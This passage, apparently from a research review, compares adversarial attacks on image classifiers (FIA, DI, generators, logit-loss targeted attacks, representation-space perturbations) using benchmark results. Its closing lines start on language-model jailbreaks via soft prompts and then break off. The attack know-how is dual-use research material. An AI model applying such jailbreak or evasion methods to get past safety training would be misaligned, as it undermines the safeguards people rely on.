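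FIA's advantage over DI depends on the victim model. DI is slightly ahead on DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, where both attacks succeed at least 97% of the time. FIA leads by 19 percentage points on Inception-v3 and by 25 on the transformer. Both leads are far larger than the random variation between runs. When Zhao and colleagues ran their tests five times on 1,000 images, the standard deviations never exceeded 1.3 points.

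Rates close to 100% leave little room for attacks to differ, so the results under a cap of 8/255 are more informative for the easy victims. Under that cap, DI beats FIA by 91.6% to 84.1% on DenseNet-121 and 92.6% to 83.8% on VGG-19. FIA still leads on Inception-v3, by 58.4% to 46.4%, but its lead on the transformer shrinks to 5.5 points (26.2% against 20.7%). ILA falls behind DI on all four victims.

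FIA's advantage over DI depends on the victim, appearing on the two networks that are hardest to fool from ResNet-50. This fits the idea that an output objective exploits details that only models similar to the surrogate share. DI had a budget of about three times as many gradients as FIA, so more computation doesn't explain FIA's lead on those victims.

The advantage of feature-level attacks is less consistent against defended classifiers. PubDef, a classifier trained on attacks from 24 public models, misclassified 92.6% of FIA's images and 85.5% of DI's. A network with standard adversarial training misclassified 25.1% and 22.9%, little more than its error rate on unaltered images.

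Zhao and colleagues also tested the attacks on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service whose design and training data are secret. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the service's top label. FIA succeeded 74% of the time, AA 67%, DI 65% and PGD 55%. They could test only 100 images per attack, so the nine-point gap between FIA and DI could easily be chance.

### Close to MI-FGSM in a larger benchmark

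Wang and colleagues' benchmark of February 2026 covers over a hundred attacks, far more than Zhao and colleagues tested. The benchmark again uses a perturbation cap of 16/255, ten steps and, for most attacks, a ResNet-50 surrogate. Wang and colleagues ran each attack on top of MI-FGSM unless the attack had its own search procedure.

Their main score for each attack is an average over 13 models: the surrogate, seven ordinary victims and five defences. Including the surrogate raises every score, because nearly every attack fools it. Including the defences narrows the differences between attacks. Against the adversarially trained network, I-FGSM, the weakest attack on most victims, scores 39.7%, while BFA, the feature-level attack with the highest average, scores only 44.6%. The last column in the table therefore averages only the seven ordinary victims.

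| Attack | Kind | Average, 13 models | Average, 7 ordinary victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | output | 38.3% | 34.3% |
| DI | input transformation | 49.6% | 50.9% |
| ILA | feature | 37.7% | 38.1% |
| FIA | feature | 38.6% | 39.4% |
| P2FA | feature | 69.3% | 79.6% |
| BFA | feature | 71.6% | 80.7% |
| OPS | input transformation | 91.2% | 96.5% |

Some of the benchmark's printed averages differ slightly from the mean of the individual rates, which is 41.0% for FIA and 39.4% for ILA. Both attacks score close to MI-FGSM whichever average is used, and they lead it by only 4 or 5 points on the seven ordinary victim models.

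The newer feature-level attacks do much better. P2FA and BFA more than double MI-FGSM's success rate on ordinary victim models. ILPD, which uses an output objective but shrinks the feature change before computing the loss, averages a 63.3% success rate over the 13 models. RPA, which changes how FIA calculates its weights, reaches 59.5%.

None of them comes close to OPS, which applies random transformations and random perturbations while computing gradients. Four other input-transformation attacks also average higher than BFA. One of these, BSR, cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them before each gradient computation. MEF, which searches for regions where the loss is high and nearly flat, reaches 77.5%. All of these attacks use the output objective that feature-level attacks were meant to improve on.

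Wang and colleagues warn against reading their results this way because an attacker can combine categories, for example by transforming the image and attacking its features at the same time. They recommend comparing attacks within a category and testing how well different kinds combine. They also note that many recent attacks gain their strength from computing extra gradients, but their tables report only success rates, not computation. OPS's 20-point lead over BFA shows that an output objective can transfer extremely well, but not that it would do so with the same amount of computation, or that features are a worse target.

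### Why the two studies disagree about FIA

Both benchmarks tested MI-FGSM, DI and FIA from a ResNet-50 on an Inception-v3 and a ViT, under the same cap.

| Victim and study | MI-FGSM | DI | FIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, Zhao and colleagues | 55.8% | 69.8% | 88.4% |
| Inception-v3, Wang and colleagues | 37.4% | 57.1% | 40.2% |
| ViT, Zhao and colleagues | 31.4% | 36.9% | 61.8% |
| ViT, Wang and colleagues | 14.5% | 27.5% | 12.6% |

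Every attack does worse in Wang and colleagues' tests, but MI-FGSM and DI lose between 9 and 18 points, while FIA loses 48 on Inception-v3 and 49 on the transformer. Different images, image sizes or versions of the victim models could produce a general drop, but something must have affected FIA in particular.

The number of steps may explain some of the difference, since Zhao and colleagues ran FIA for 50 steps and Wang and colleagues ran it for 10. It can't easily explain all of it, because FIA's developers also used 10 steps, and their attack still beat MI-FGSM by about 23 points with a ResNet-152 as the source model.

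The surrogate's weights are another possible explanation. If Wang and colleagues followed their own advice, they attacked a ResNet-50 trained with the newer recipe. Its stronger data augmentation may change which middle-layer features matter or how FIA's masked copies affect them. The recipe could also make the surrogate less useful for transfer in general, which would help explain the weaker results for MI-FGSM and DI.

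The choice of layer is a third candidate. Zhao and colleagues attacked conv3_x, the best stage in their layer sweep. A worse layer would weaken FIA but not MI-FGSM or DI, since neither targets a layer.

The results for NAA, which resembles FIA, also suggest that the settings matter. NAA does nearly as well as FIA in Zhao and colleagues' study, but in Wang and colleagues' benchmark its success rate averages 40.5%, and it fools the surrogate only 84.7% of the time. Such a low rate on the surrogate may mean that NAA was run with too few steps or on a poorly chosen layer. RPA, which uses FIA's loss with different weights, does well in the same benchmark, so feature-level objectives in general weren't the problem there.

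None of these reasons has been tested. Separating them would require running FIA with both sets of ResNet-50 weights at a fixed layer and number of steps, then varying the layer and the number of steps in turn. Until then, FIA's 41-point gain over PGD on the transformer is best read as a result for one configuration.

### Trained generators

The attacks so far search for a new perturbation for every image. A generative attack instead trains a separate network, the generator G, to produce perturbations. The attacker keeps the surrogate's weights fixed and adjusts G's weights over many training images until its outputs disturb the surrogate as much as possible. G can then alter any new image in a single pass, with the result clipped to fit the budget:

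x′ = clip(G(x))

Because the training loss can be an output loss or a feature loss, generators offer a fairly direct way to compare the two.

Zhao and colleagues tested five such attacks. The four compared here were trained to fool a ResNet-152. The fifth, TTP, is built for targeted attacks and used a ResNet-50. GAP uses the cross-entropy loss on the surrogate's output. CDA's loss also uses the output, but it compares the surrogate's predictions for the altered and original images. GAPF follows GAP's procedure but replaces the cross-entropy loss with one that maximises feature distance at a middle layer. BIA also uses a feature loss, but first pools each layer's channels into one map.

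| Generator | Training loss | DenseNet-121, 16/255 | ViT, 16/255 | DenseNet-121, 8/255 | ViT, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | output | 82.1% | 34.8% | 39.4% | 14.7% |
| CDA | output | 99.2% | 82.1% | 45.4% | 15.9% |
| GAPF | feature | 99.6% | 72.5% | 93.5% | 22.9% |
| BIA | feature | 97.1% | 50.3% | 72.3% | 18.7% |

The comparison between GAP and GAPF comes closest to changing only the loss, and the feature loss does better in every case. Under the smaller cap, success on DenseNet-121 rises from 39.4% with GAP to 93.5% with GAPF. Zhao and colleagues conclude that feature losses work better than output losses for generators, and at 8/255 both GAPF and BIA beat GAP and CDA.

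The conclusion is weaker at 16/255, where CDA beats BIA on both victims and beats GAPF on the transformer by nearly 10 points. Moving from GAP to CDA replaces one output loss with another, yet it raises success on the transformer by 47 points, compared with 38 for moving from GAP to GAPF. A feature loss can therefore look better than it is when it is compared with a poor output loss.

Wang and colleagues' results contradict this for the transformer. Their benchmark lists CDA as CDTP and includes a feature-distance generator called LTP, which appears to be the same attack as GAPF. With perturbations capped at 16/255, LTP succeeded 53.5% of the time on their ViT and CDTP 38.3%. Averaged over all 13 models, the success rates were 75.1% for LTP and 69.6% for CDTP.

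Feature distance works far better in a generator than in attacks that search separately for each image. This may be because a generator uses the same weights to disturb thousands of images, so it can't rely on features that are easy to change in one photograph but irrelevant to the class. Zhao and colleagues found that generators tend to produce much the same pattern for every image. For example, classifiers labelled almost all of CDA's images "harp". Nobody has tested whether sharing weights across images explains the difference.

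Generators also have drawbacks that success rates don't measure. They need extra training images and computing time before the first attack, and their perturbations are easier to see. In a user study where ten graduate students compared pairs of altered images, the generative attacks were judged the most visible.

The 2025 attack on self-supervised transformer features, which Wang and colleagues list as DSVA, also uses a generator. The features come from two vision transformers trained without class labels. DINO's features describe the overall structure of an image, and MAE's describe local texture. The generator learns to change an image so that both sets of features differ from those of the original.

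Neither network has class scores for the attack to overfit, so DSVA is a good test of whether features alone are enough. It succeeded on 90.3% of images against VGG-16 and 89.3% against Inception-v3, so an attacker can fool ordinary classifiers using a surrogate that isn't a classifier. It was also the best generator on ViT, at 56.3%, but LTP was close behind there and far ahead on the three other transformer-based victims, for example by 94.1% to 53.1% on Swin. DSVA averaged 58.5% over all 13 models. Transformer features helped most against the victim with the most similar design, and class-free features weren't generally better than an ordinary classifier's.

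### Against a stronger output attack

The largest gains for feature-level attacks come from comparisons with PGD, I-FGSM or MI-FGSM, all of which compute gradients on the unaltered image. TA-Bench measures how much of the gain remains when the output attack also alters the image at random. Li and colleagues, who also developed ILPD, used 5,000 images, capped the perturbation at 8/255, and ran each single-image attack for 100 steps. Ten networks served in turn as surrogate and victim, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and one network of neither type.

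For the stronger search, Li and colleagues tried many combinations of known techniques and kept the best. At each step, the search adds noise to the image, drops random patches of the perturbation, resizes and pads the image, shifts it slightly, and uses a form of momentum. It computes only one gradient per step, so it takes about as much computation as I-FGSM. They then ran the feature-level attacks with the same search.

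Li and colleagues report the victims' accuracy. All the victims classified the unaltered images correctly, so subtracting that accuracy from 100% gives the success rate in the table, averaged over all ten surrogates.

| Objective | With I-FGSM | With the stronger search |
|---|---|---|
| Classification loss | 8.4% | 57.6% |
| TAP | 8.8% | 48.5% |
| FIA | 19.9% | 45.9% |
| ILA++ (learned guide) | 20.2% | 58.5% |
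| NAA | 27.4% | 57.4% |

With the simple search, FIA and ILA++ more than double the success rate of the classification loss, and NAA more than triples it. With the stronger search, ILA++ beats the classification loss by about 1 point, NAA ties with it, and TAP and FIA do worse. Switching from the simple search to the stronger one raises the classification loss's success rate by 49 points, while keeping the simple search and switching to the best feature objective raises it by only 19 points.

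How far FIA falls behind the classification loss depends on the surrogate. From ResNet-50, where FIA did better than NAA with the simple search, the gap is small, at 61.8% compared with 64.3%. From EfficientNetV2, a newer convolutional network, FIA reaches 23.1% compared with 47.0%. The researchers tuned each attack's settings on a separate set of 500 images, so poorly chosen settings are unlikely to explain the gap.

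The stronger output attack had a small advantage because Li and colleagues chose its combination of techniques by testing on the same ten networks. However, they reached the same general conclusions when they tried the attacks on 15 other victims. The output attack could still be improved, since adding SGM, which sends more of the gradient through the skip connections of the ResNet-50 surrogate, raised its success rate from 64.3% to 68.0%.

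The benefits of feature objectives and image alterations may overlap. Random resizing and noise plausibly have much the same effect as FIA's masked copies, so an attack that already uses one would gain little from the other. Li and colleagues ran controls for VT and two other output attacks that would help to test this, but they didn't run them for FIA.

The same output attack also beats the trained generators. With a ResNet-152 as the source model, it succeeds 68.9% of the time on average, compared with 47.1% for GAPF, 31.8% for BIA and 30.0% for CDA. Among the convolutional networks, GAPF comes close to the output attack on ResNet-50 and slightly beats it on VGG-19. On ViT-B, however, GAPF succeeds only 14.2% of the time, no better than CDA, while the output attack succeeds 50.5% of the time.

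There is good evidence that FIA, ILA++ and NAA outperform output attacks that don't transform the image. Zhao and colleagues' results show that FIA can also beat attacks that use a single kind of transformation when the victim is unlike the surrogate, but TA-Bench gives no evidence of a general advantage once several kinds are combined. BFA and P2FA are newer than TA-Bench, and Wang and colleagues chose not to combine attacks from different categories, so it is still unknown whether these two would keep their lead over MI-FGSM if both sides transformed the image.

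## Feature and logit objectives in targeted attacks

An untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier can succeed with any of 999 wrong classes, but a targeted attack needs one chosen class. For an untargeted attack on a photograph of a panda to transfer, roughly the same changes must remove the evidence for "panda" in both the surrogate and the victim. A targeted attack that changes the label to "fire engine" also requires both models to use similar evidence for "fire engine".

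Making another model predict a chosen class is much harder than making it misclassify an image. When Inkawhich and colleagues used a targeted version of MI-FGSM to generate adversarial images on DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 misclassified 45.5% of them but put only 2.2% in the target class. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) estimated how readily individual images transfer on a scale from 0 to 1, and found a mean of 0.02 for targeted transfer. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) proposes that transfer gets worse as the target gets more precise. CIFAR-10 has ten possible labels, while a speech recogniser has about 10²⁶ possible transcriptions of five words, which could explain why targeted attacks on speech rarely transfer.

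The success of a targeted attack also depends on which class it targets. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) ranked the classes by the probability the classifier assigned to each for the unaltered image. Targeting the second-ranked class is almost the same as an untargeted attack, and an attack using the cross-entropy loss succeeded 89.9% of the time with that target, compared with 25.1% when the target was the last-ranked class.

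### The Activation Attack

The Activation Attack (AA) tries to reach a chosen class by copying the features of an image that belongs to it. Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, take a photograph q of the target class and search for the image x′ that solves

minimise ‖h(x′) − h(q)‖₂ subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Sabour and colleagues had used nearly the same objective, but AA uses momentum in its search and is designed to transfer between models. The attacker keeps a small library of photographs for each class, 20 in the ImageNet tests, and picks the one from the target class whose features are furthest from those of x. The search takes ten steps.

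The table shows results against ResNet-50 at a cap of 0.07 (about 18/255), with AA at its best layer. Both attacks were targeted.

| Surrogate and images | Attack | Any error | Target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | MI-FGSM | 84.1% | 42.5% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | AA | 91.5% | 75.1% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | MI-FGSM | 76.2% | 37.7% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | AA | 80.8% | 55.6% |
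| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | MI-FGSM | 47.8% | 2.25% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | AA | 80.6% | 2.57% |

On CIFAR-10, AA raises targeted success by 18 to 33 points. On ImageNet it causes far more errors than MI-FGSM but hardly more of the intended ones. (The high error rate doesn't contradict AA's weak score in untargeted tests, because there it competed with attacks that were also untargeted.)

Inkawhich and colleagues blame the ImageNet networks, which misclassify about a quarter of ordinary images and may arrange their classes less similarly to one another than the CIFAR-10 networks do. They also found that no layer of DenseNet-121 separated the ImageNet classes well. Features close to those of one fire engine image may therefore lie outside the region the network classifies as "fire engine".

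Their results also suggest a simpler problem than poor transfer, which is that AA usually failed on the surrogate, the attacker's own model. Among the ImageNet examples that reached the target class on the surrogate, 8.63% also reached it on the victim. Only 2.57% of all examples reached it on the victim, so at most 2.57/8.63, or 30%, can have reached it on the surrogate.

### Modelling a whole class

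The feature-distribution attack, which the same group published in 2020, replaces the single photograph with a model of the class. (Its usual abbreviation, FDA, also belongs to an unrelated attack that FIA's developers tested.) The model is one of the small auxiliary classifiers that the group also used to measure how well layers separate classes. It has two hidden layers of 200 units and estimates p(t | h(x)), the probability that a layer's features come from an image of the target class t. The best version of the attack solves

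maximise p(t | h(x′)) + η · ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂ / ‖h(x)‖₂

The first term makes the features look like those of the target class, and the second moves them away from where they started. The objective refers to a class but doesn't use g, the later part of the surrogate, so it is still feature-level.

Inkawhich and colleagues trained auxiliary classifiers for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and ran every attack for ten steps, with perturbations capped at 16/255. The figures are targeted success rates.

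| Attack | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Class probability only | 18.1% | 12.6% |
| Class probability and distance | 30.9% | 24.3% |

The distance term adds about 12 points even though its weight η is only 0.000001. A likely reason is that the gradient of the first term almost disappears once the auxiliary classifier is nearly certain of the target class. The attack rescales each gradient and uses only signs to change the pixels, so at that stage even a tiny distance term can determine the direction of the change.

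Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, extended the attack to several layers and added the surrogate's own classification loss:

maximise Σₗ λₗ · [p(t | hₗ(x′)) + η · dₗ(x′)] − γ · J(x′, t)

Here dₗ is the relative feature distance at layer l, the weights λₗ are equal and sum to one, and J is the cross-entropy loss for the target class. The added loss depends on g, so the full version combines a feature objective with an output objective. Each figure below is an average over 75,000 attacks with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, again with ten steps and a perturbation cap of 16/255.

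| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| One layer | 19.4% | 13.6% |
| Five layers | 38.6% | 31.0% |
| One layer and output | 40.3% | 24.9% |
| Five layers and output | 57.9% | 43.5% |

On DenseNet-121, adding the output loss to the one-layer attack helps about as much as adding four more layers. Without the output loss, evidence for the target class is strong in the surrogate's middle layers but falls sharply in its last few. The output loss fixes this drop, and the improvement carries over to the victim model.

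Adding the output loss can also lower the attack's success. In another test, the surrogate was a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the victim was a DenseNet-121 trained on only 15 broad classes. The five-layer attack succeeded 45.5% of the time without the output loss and 36.3% with it, compared with 3.3% for MI-FGSM. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that the two networks' class boundaries were too different for the surrogate's output to be a useful guide. Adding the output loss raised the five-layer attack's success by 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points under other mismatches in training data, where the surrogate and victim were trained on overlapping sets of 15 classes with entirely different photographs, or the surrogate was trained on only a subset of the victim's data.

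### Raising the target's logit

The feature attacks were compared with weak output attacks. Every attack under a pixel cap ran for only ten steps, and the output attacks computed their gradients without first transforming the image. Zhao, Liu and Larson found that output attacks do far better with random image transformations, a few hundred steps and a simpler loss.

Their logit attack maximises z(t), the target's logit. The cross-entropy loss for the target, by comparison, is

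J(x′, t) = −z(t) + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

and its derivative with respect to z(t) is p(t) − 1. When the surrogate gives the target a probability of 0.1, the derivative has size 0.9. At a probability of 0.99 its size is only 0.01. Zhao, Liu and Larson argue that a cross-entropy attack therefore stalls once the surrogate is confident, while the logit attack keeps going because its derivative always has size 1. Untargeted attacks avoid this problem, since the derivative with respect to the true class's logit grows as the attack succeeds.

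That can't be the full explanation, because their attacks also rescale each gradient and use only its signs, so its size hardly matters. The gradients of the two losses also differ in direction. Cross-entropy raises the target's logit but also lowers those of competing classes, especially the classes to which the surrogate assigns the highest probability, and these may be different on the victim. The Carlini-Wagner loss, which uses logits but also lowers the strongest competitor's, did consistently worse than the plain logit loss, which fits this idea.

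The tests used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a ResNet-50 surrogate and a perturbation cap of 16/255. Both attacks combined momentum, diverse inputs (DI) and gradient smoothing that imitates small shifts of the image.

| Victim | Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
| VGG-16 | cross-entropy | 17.3% | 27.3% | 30.4% |
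| VGG-16 | logit | 24.0% | 55.7% | 62.7% |
| Inception-v3 | cross-entropy | 2.4% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| Inception-v3 | logit | 3.0% | 7.2% | 9.4% |

On DenseNet-121, the logit loss leads by 2 points after 20 steps and by 30 points after 300, so stopping at 20 steps would make the choice of loss seem almost irrelevant. Earlier studies of targeted attacks typically used 20 steps or fewer, as studies of untargeted attacks do, but untargeted attacks converge much faster.

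Stopping an attack early can reverse the ranking of two losses. Po+Trip, an earlier loss designed for targeted attacks, increases the size of the gradient as the attack proceeds. In a test with several surrogates at once, its success rate was higher than cross-entropy's after 20 steps (56.8% vs. 51.6%) but lower after 100 (84.4% vs. 87.7%).

The transformations matter at least as much as the number of steps. Zhao, Liu and Larson found that DI alone produced substantial targeted transfer, while momentum or gradient smoothing alone made little difference. With all three, cross-entropy reached 26.9% on DenseNet-121 in 20 steps, compared with 3.0% for ten steps of MI-FGSM in the multi-layer study. The two studies used different images, but the size of the gap suggests that the feature attacks had been beating an output attack that was easy to improve.

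### Was the comparison with features fair?

Zhao, Liu and Larson compared the logit attack directly with the multi-layer feature attack in only one setting, because the code for the feature attack wasn't public. In that setting, the attacks started from random noise and could change it without limit.

| Attack from ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Four layers and output | 65.8% | 48.1% |
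| Cross-entropy | 69.3% | 54.1% |
| Logit | 84.1% | 74.2% |

The feature attack's figures are those published by Inkawhich and colleagues. Their output baseline, PGD, reached 10.1% on DenseNet-121. Cross-entropy's rise from about 10% to 69% probably comes mostly from the random transformations, which the feature attack didn't use. The result shows that an output objective with transformations beats a largely feature-level objective without them. Neither study compared the objectives directly by giving both the same transformations and 300 steps under a normal pixel cap.

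The logit attack was also competitive with TTP, which trains a separate generator for each target class. On DenseNet-121, TTP had the higher success rate with perturbations capped at 16/255 (79.6% vs. 75.9%), but the logit attack did better at 8/255 (44.5% vs. 37.5%). The logit attack also made Google Cloud Vision return the target class for 18 of 100 images, compared with 7 for cross-entropy.

### Features as an addition to an output attack

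Later work mostly adds a feature objective to an output attack instead of replacing the attack. Feature-space fine-tuning (FFT) starts from a finished adversarial image and adjusts it to strengthen middle-layer features that support the target class and weaken those that support the original class. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) applied both FFT and ILA to images from a cross-entropy attack on ResNet-50.

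| Victim | Cross-entropy | With ILA | With FFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 44.9% | 61.9% | 60.4% |
| VGG-16 | 30.5% | 41.1% | 49.3% |
| Inception-v3 | 3.9% | 9.8% | 9.0% |

Both methods clearly improve the cross-entropy attack, but simply switching to the logit loss may do as much. The cross-entropy figures here are within 3 points of those that Zhao, Liu and Larson got after 300 steps, and their logit attack reached 72.5%, 62.7% and 9.4% on the same three designs.

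Feature tuning can still help after a logit attack. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* introduces a method that averages along the fine-tuning process. The method raised the logit attack's success by about ten percent on DenseNet-121 and almost doubled it on Inception-v3.

Combining feature and logit objectives in a single loss is harder. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) adds a term that rewards similar features in the whole image and a random crop of it. The gain was small when this term was added to the logit loss. The paper attributes this to the logit term dominating, since the logit can grow without limit and the similarity is bounded.

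Clean Feature Mixup (CFM) leaves the logit loss unchanged. At each layer it disturbs, the surrogate's features become

(1 − α) · h(x′) + α · h(c)

Here c is an unaltered image, either the original of x′ or another from the same batch, and α is a random number between 0 and 0.75 for each channel. Byun and colleagues gave every attack in their comparison the logit loss and 300 steps, except that CFM got 299 to offset the extra pass that stores the clean features. Some competing attacks compute several gradients per step, so the effect of mixing is clearest when the same random-resizing attack is run with and without it. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, adding CFM raised that attack's average success rate on nine other networks from 44.0% to 72.0%, while computing time rose only from 3.3 to 3.7 seconds per image.

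This large gain comes from changing features, not from a feature-level objective. CFM randomly alters features, roughly as DI randomly alters pixels, so that the attack learns to succeed despite the interference. *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup* (2024), which adds learned feature perturbations to the mixture, calls the approach feature-level augmentation.

### The 2026 benchmark

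Wang and colleagues tested these attacks together. They used the same surrogate design, cap and 13 models as in their untargeted benchmark, but ran the attacks for 300 steps. The table again adds a separate average for the seven ordinary victim models.

| Attack | Objective | Surrogate | 7 ordinary victims | All 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFM | logit, with mixed features | 99.1% | 47.6% | 37.7% |
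| Logit | output | 57.2% | 14.6% | 14.8% |
| Logit Margin | output | 56.5% | 14.4% | 14.5% |
| FFT | feature | 97.3% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Po+Trip | output | 100.0% | 6.4% | 11.6% |
| BFA | feature | 24.8% | 3.7% | 4.3% |

Wang and colleagues' own results contradict their conclusion that manipulating intermediate representations consistently outperforms manipulating the final logits. They cite CFM, FFT and Po+Trip as examples of the first approach, and Logit and Logit Margin as examples of the second.

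FFT has a lower average than either logit attack, and the plain logit attack beats it on all seven ordinary victim models. The overall averages are close only because they include the surrogate, which FFT fools far more often. Po+Trip's loss compares logits with the target label, so it doesn't manipulate intermediate representations, and it also does worse than the logit attacks. CFM easily outperforms the others, but it maximises the target class's logit.

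In the benchmark, the logit attack reached the target class on the surrogate only 57.2% of the time. This is suspiciously low, since Byun and colleagues got 98.9% on their ResNet-50 with the same loss and DI. Different weights or settings may have lowered the benchmark score. If so, a better run would probably increase the logit attack's lead over FFT and reduce CFM's lead over the logit attack. The comparison by Byun and colleagues is therefore better evidence of how much feature mixing helps.

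Image transformations can help even more. L2T, which learns a combination of transformations to apply at each step, averages 77.6% on the seven ordinary victim models, 30 percentage points above CFM.

Untargeted results are a poor guide to targeted ones, as BFA shows. It averaged 80.7% on the same seven victims in the untargeted benchmark but 3.7% here. Its weights are designed to find the features that support the class already in the image. Suppressing those features can stop a model from classifying an image as a panda, but it gives the attack little guidance on how to get the image classified as a fire engine. BFA reached the target on the surrogate in only 24.8% of cases, so most of its failures, like AA's on ImageNet, happened before transfer. OPS, which uses an output objective, also fell from 96.5% to 23.7% on the same victims, so the drop isn't unique to feature-level attacks.

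## Changing the input and changing the representation

Every attack described so far produces an altered image, which the victim model processes from the first layer on. To make a representation-space perturbation, the researcher instead runs an unaltered image x through the network up to some layer, adds a vector δ to the features h(x) there, and lets the remaining layers compute the output from h(x) + δ.

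Researchers use nearly the same words for this as for feature-level attacks. Inkawhich and colleagues put "feature space perturbations" in the title of their Activation Attack paper, although that attack changes only pixels. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* uses "feature space attacks" for adversarial noise made to manipulate the intermediate layers, and credits such attacks with state-of-the-art transfer in many cases. Then in October 2025 Gupta and colleagues reported, in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, that "representation-space attacks" mostly fail to transfer. The two claims sound contradictory, but they concern different attacks:

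| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the attacker measures |
|---|---|---|
| Output objective | pixels | final scores or loss |
| Feature-level objective | pixels | intermediate features |
| Representation-space perturbation | intermediate features | usually final scores or loss |

### A rotated copy of a network

Gupta and colleagues begin with a proof about a very simple network. Its output is a single score,

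f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) holds H features and the readout w holds one weight for each. They build a second network by rotating the features and rotating the readout to match:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x), w̃ = Qᵀw

The rotations cancel, because w̃ · φ̃(x) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x). Both networks therefore give the same score to every input. If an altered input lowers the first network's score by 3, it lowers the second's by 3 too, so input changes transfer perfectly.

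Now suppose the attacker adds the same vector δ to the features of both networks. The first score changes by w · δ and the second by w̃ · δ, which equals w · Qδ. If the length of δ can't exceed ε, the most damaging choice points along w (or directly against it, to lower the score) and changes the first score by ε‖w‖. The fraction of this effect that carries over to the second network is

R = (w · Qw) / ‖w‖²

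This is the cosine of the angle between w and its rotated copy. It equals 1 only if the rotation leaves w unchanged.

In the example below, network B is network A turned by 90 degrees.

| | Network A | Score | Network B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout | (3, 1) | | (−1, 3) | |
| Features of the original image | (2, 1) | 7 | (−1, 2) | 7 |
| Features of an altered image | (1, 1) | 4 | (−1, 1) | 4 |
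| Original features plus (−3, −1) | (−1, 0) | −3 | (−4, 1) | 7 |

The altered image lowers both scores by 3. The vector (−3, −1) lowers A's score by 10, the most that any vector of its length can, but leaves B's unchanged. If B's representation were turned 180 degrees from A's, the same vector would raise B's score by 10.

A real hidden layer has thousands of features. A random rotation sends w in a random direction, and two random directions in a space that large are almost always nearly perpendicular. Gupta and colleagues show that R has a mean of 0, a variance of 1/H, and an average absolute value of about √(2/(πH)). That average falls from 64% in two dimensions to about 1.2% in 4,096, the width of several models they tested. Even this small effect moves the score in the wrong direction half the time. By their bound, the chance that at least a tenth of the original effect carries over,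 in either direction, is below 3 in a billion.

The vector fails in B because its coordinates are given in A's axes. The same change expressed in B's axes, as Q⁻¹δ, would have its full effect. So the vector can fail even when the two networks have learned the same things, as the proof assumes they have.

Real networks don't meet either assumption of the proof. They don't compute identical functions, so input changes transfer imperfectly. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) derived cases in which input changes don't transfer at all, and Nakkiran built images that fooled one ResNet18 but almost never fooled a second. Real networks also differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues concede. However, Wiedeman and Wang found a linear relationship between the late features of small networks, which makes the proof's setup less artificial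 than it looks.

### Ten classifiers that differ only in their seed

Networks with the same design and training data can use different axes, because the units in a layer have no natural order. Swapping two units, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, leaves the network's function unchanged. Training starts from random weights, so there is no reason to expect the unit that responds to fur to be in the same position in two networks. Reordering units is a special case of the transform in the proof.

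To test this on classifiers, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. They attacked the networks with universal perturbations, which are single changes applied to every image. Some changed the pixels and others changed the features at a hidden layer. On the network used to build them, the feature changes worked as well as established pixel attacks. The pixel changes fooled the other networks about as often as they fooled the first, or slightly less often, but the feature changes had little effect on the other networks at any hidden layer tested.

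Transfer between separately trained networks is about easiest when they share the same design and training data, so the near-perfect transfer of pixel changes wouldn't hold between, for example, a ResNet and a vision transformer. The failure of feature changes to transfer is more convincing under these conditions, because they make the networks more likely to end up alike. A later version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, reports the same failure for ImageNet classifiers.

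### Why feature-level attacks escape the problem

FIA's weights and ILA's guide are also defined along the surrogate's own feature axes, so adding them to another network's features would be useless. But the attacker uses them only to choose an image, and the victim then computes its own features from that image.

In the example, an attacker with access only to network A could use a feature-level objective to alter an image so that A's features move from (2, 1) to (1, 1). Network B's features for the altered image are (−1, 1), and its score falls by 3 points, as A's does. When two networks are related by a rotation, every altered image transfers perfectly, whether the attacker found it with the cross-entropy loss, ILA or FIA.

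The proof therefore gives no reason to expect feature-level objectives to transfer better or worse than output objectives. Any difference in transfer must come from differences between the functions that real networks compute, and the proof assumes there are none. This also applies to P2FA, because it takes steps in feature space only to find an image.

Adding a vector to a victim model's hidden layer requires write access to its internals, which someone who can only submit images doesn't have. The transfer tests on ten ResNet18s are therefore experiments on how networks represent images, not simulations of an attack on a deployed classifier.

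### Vectors and words in language models

Gupta and colleagues ran a similar test on language models using jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a request its safety training should make it refuse. A language model converts each word or word fragment of a prompt into a vector, called an embedding, before its first layer. A soft prompt is a set of extra vectors that a researcher inserts at that point. These vectors needn't correspond to any words, so a user couldn't type them into a chat window.

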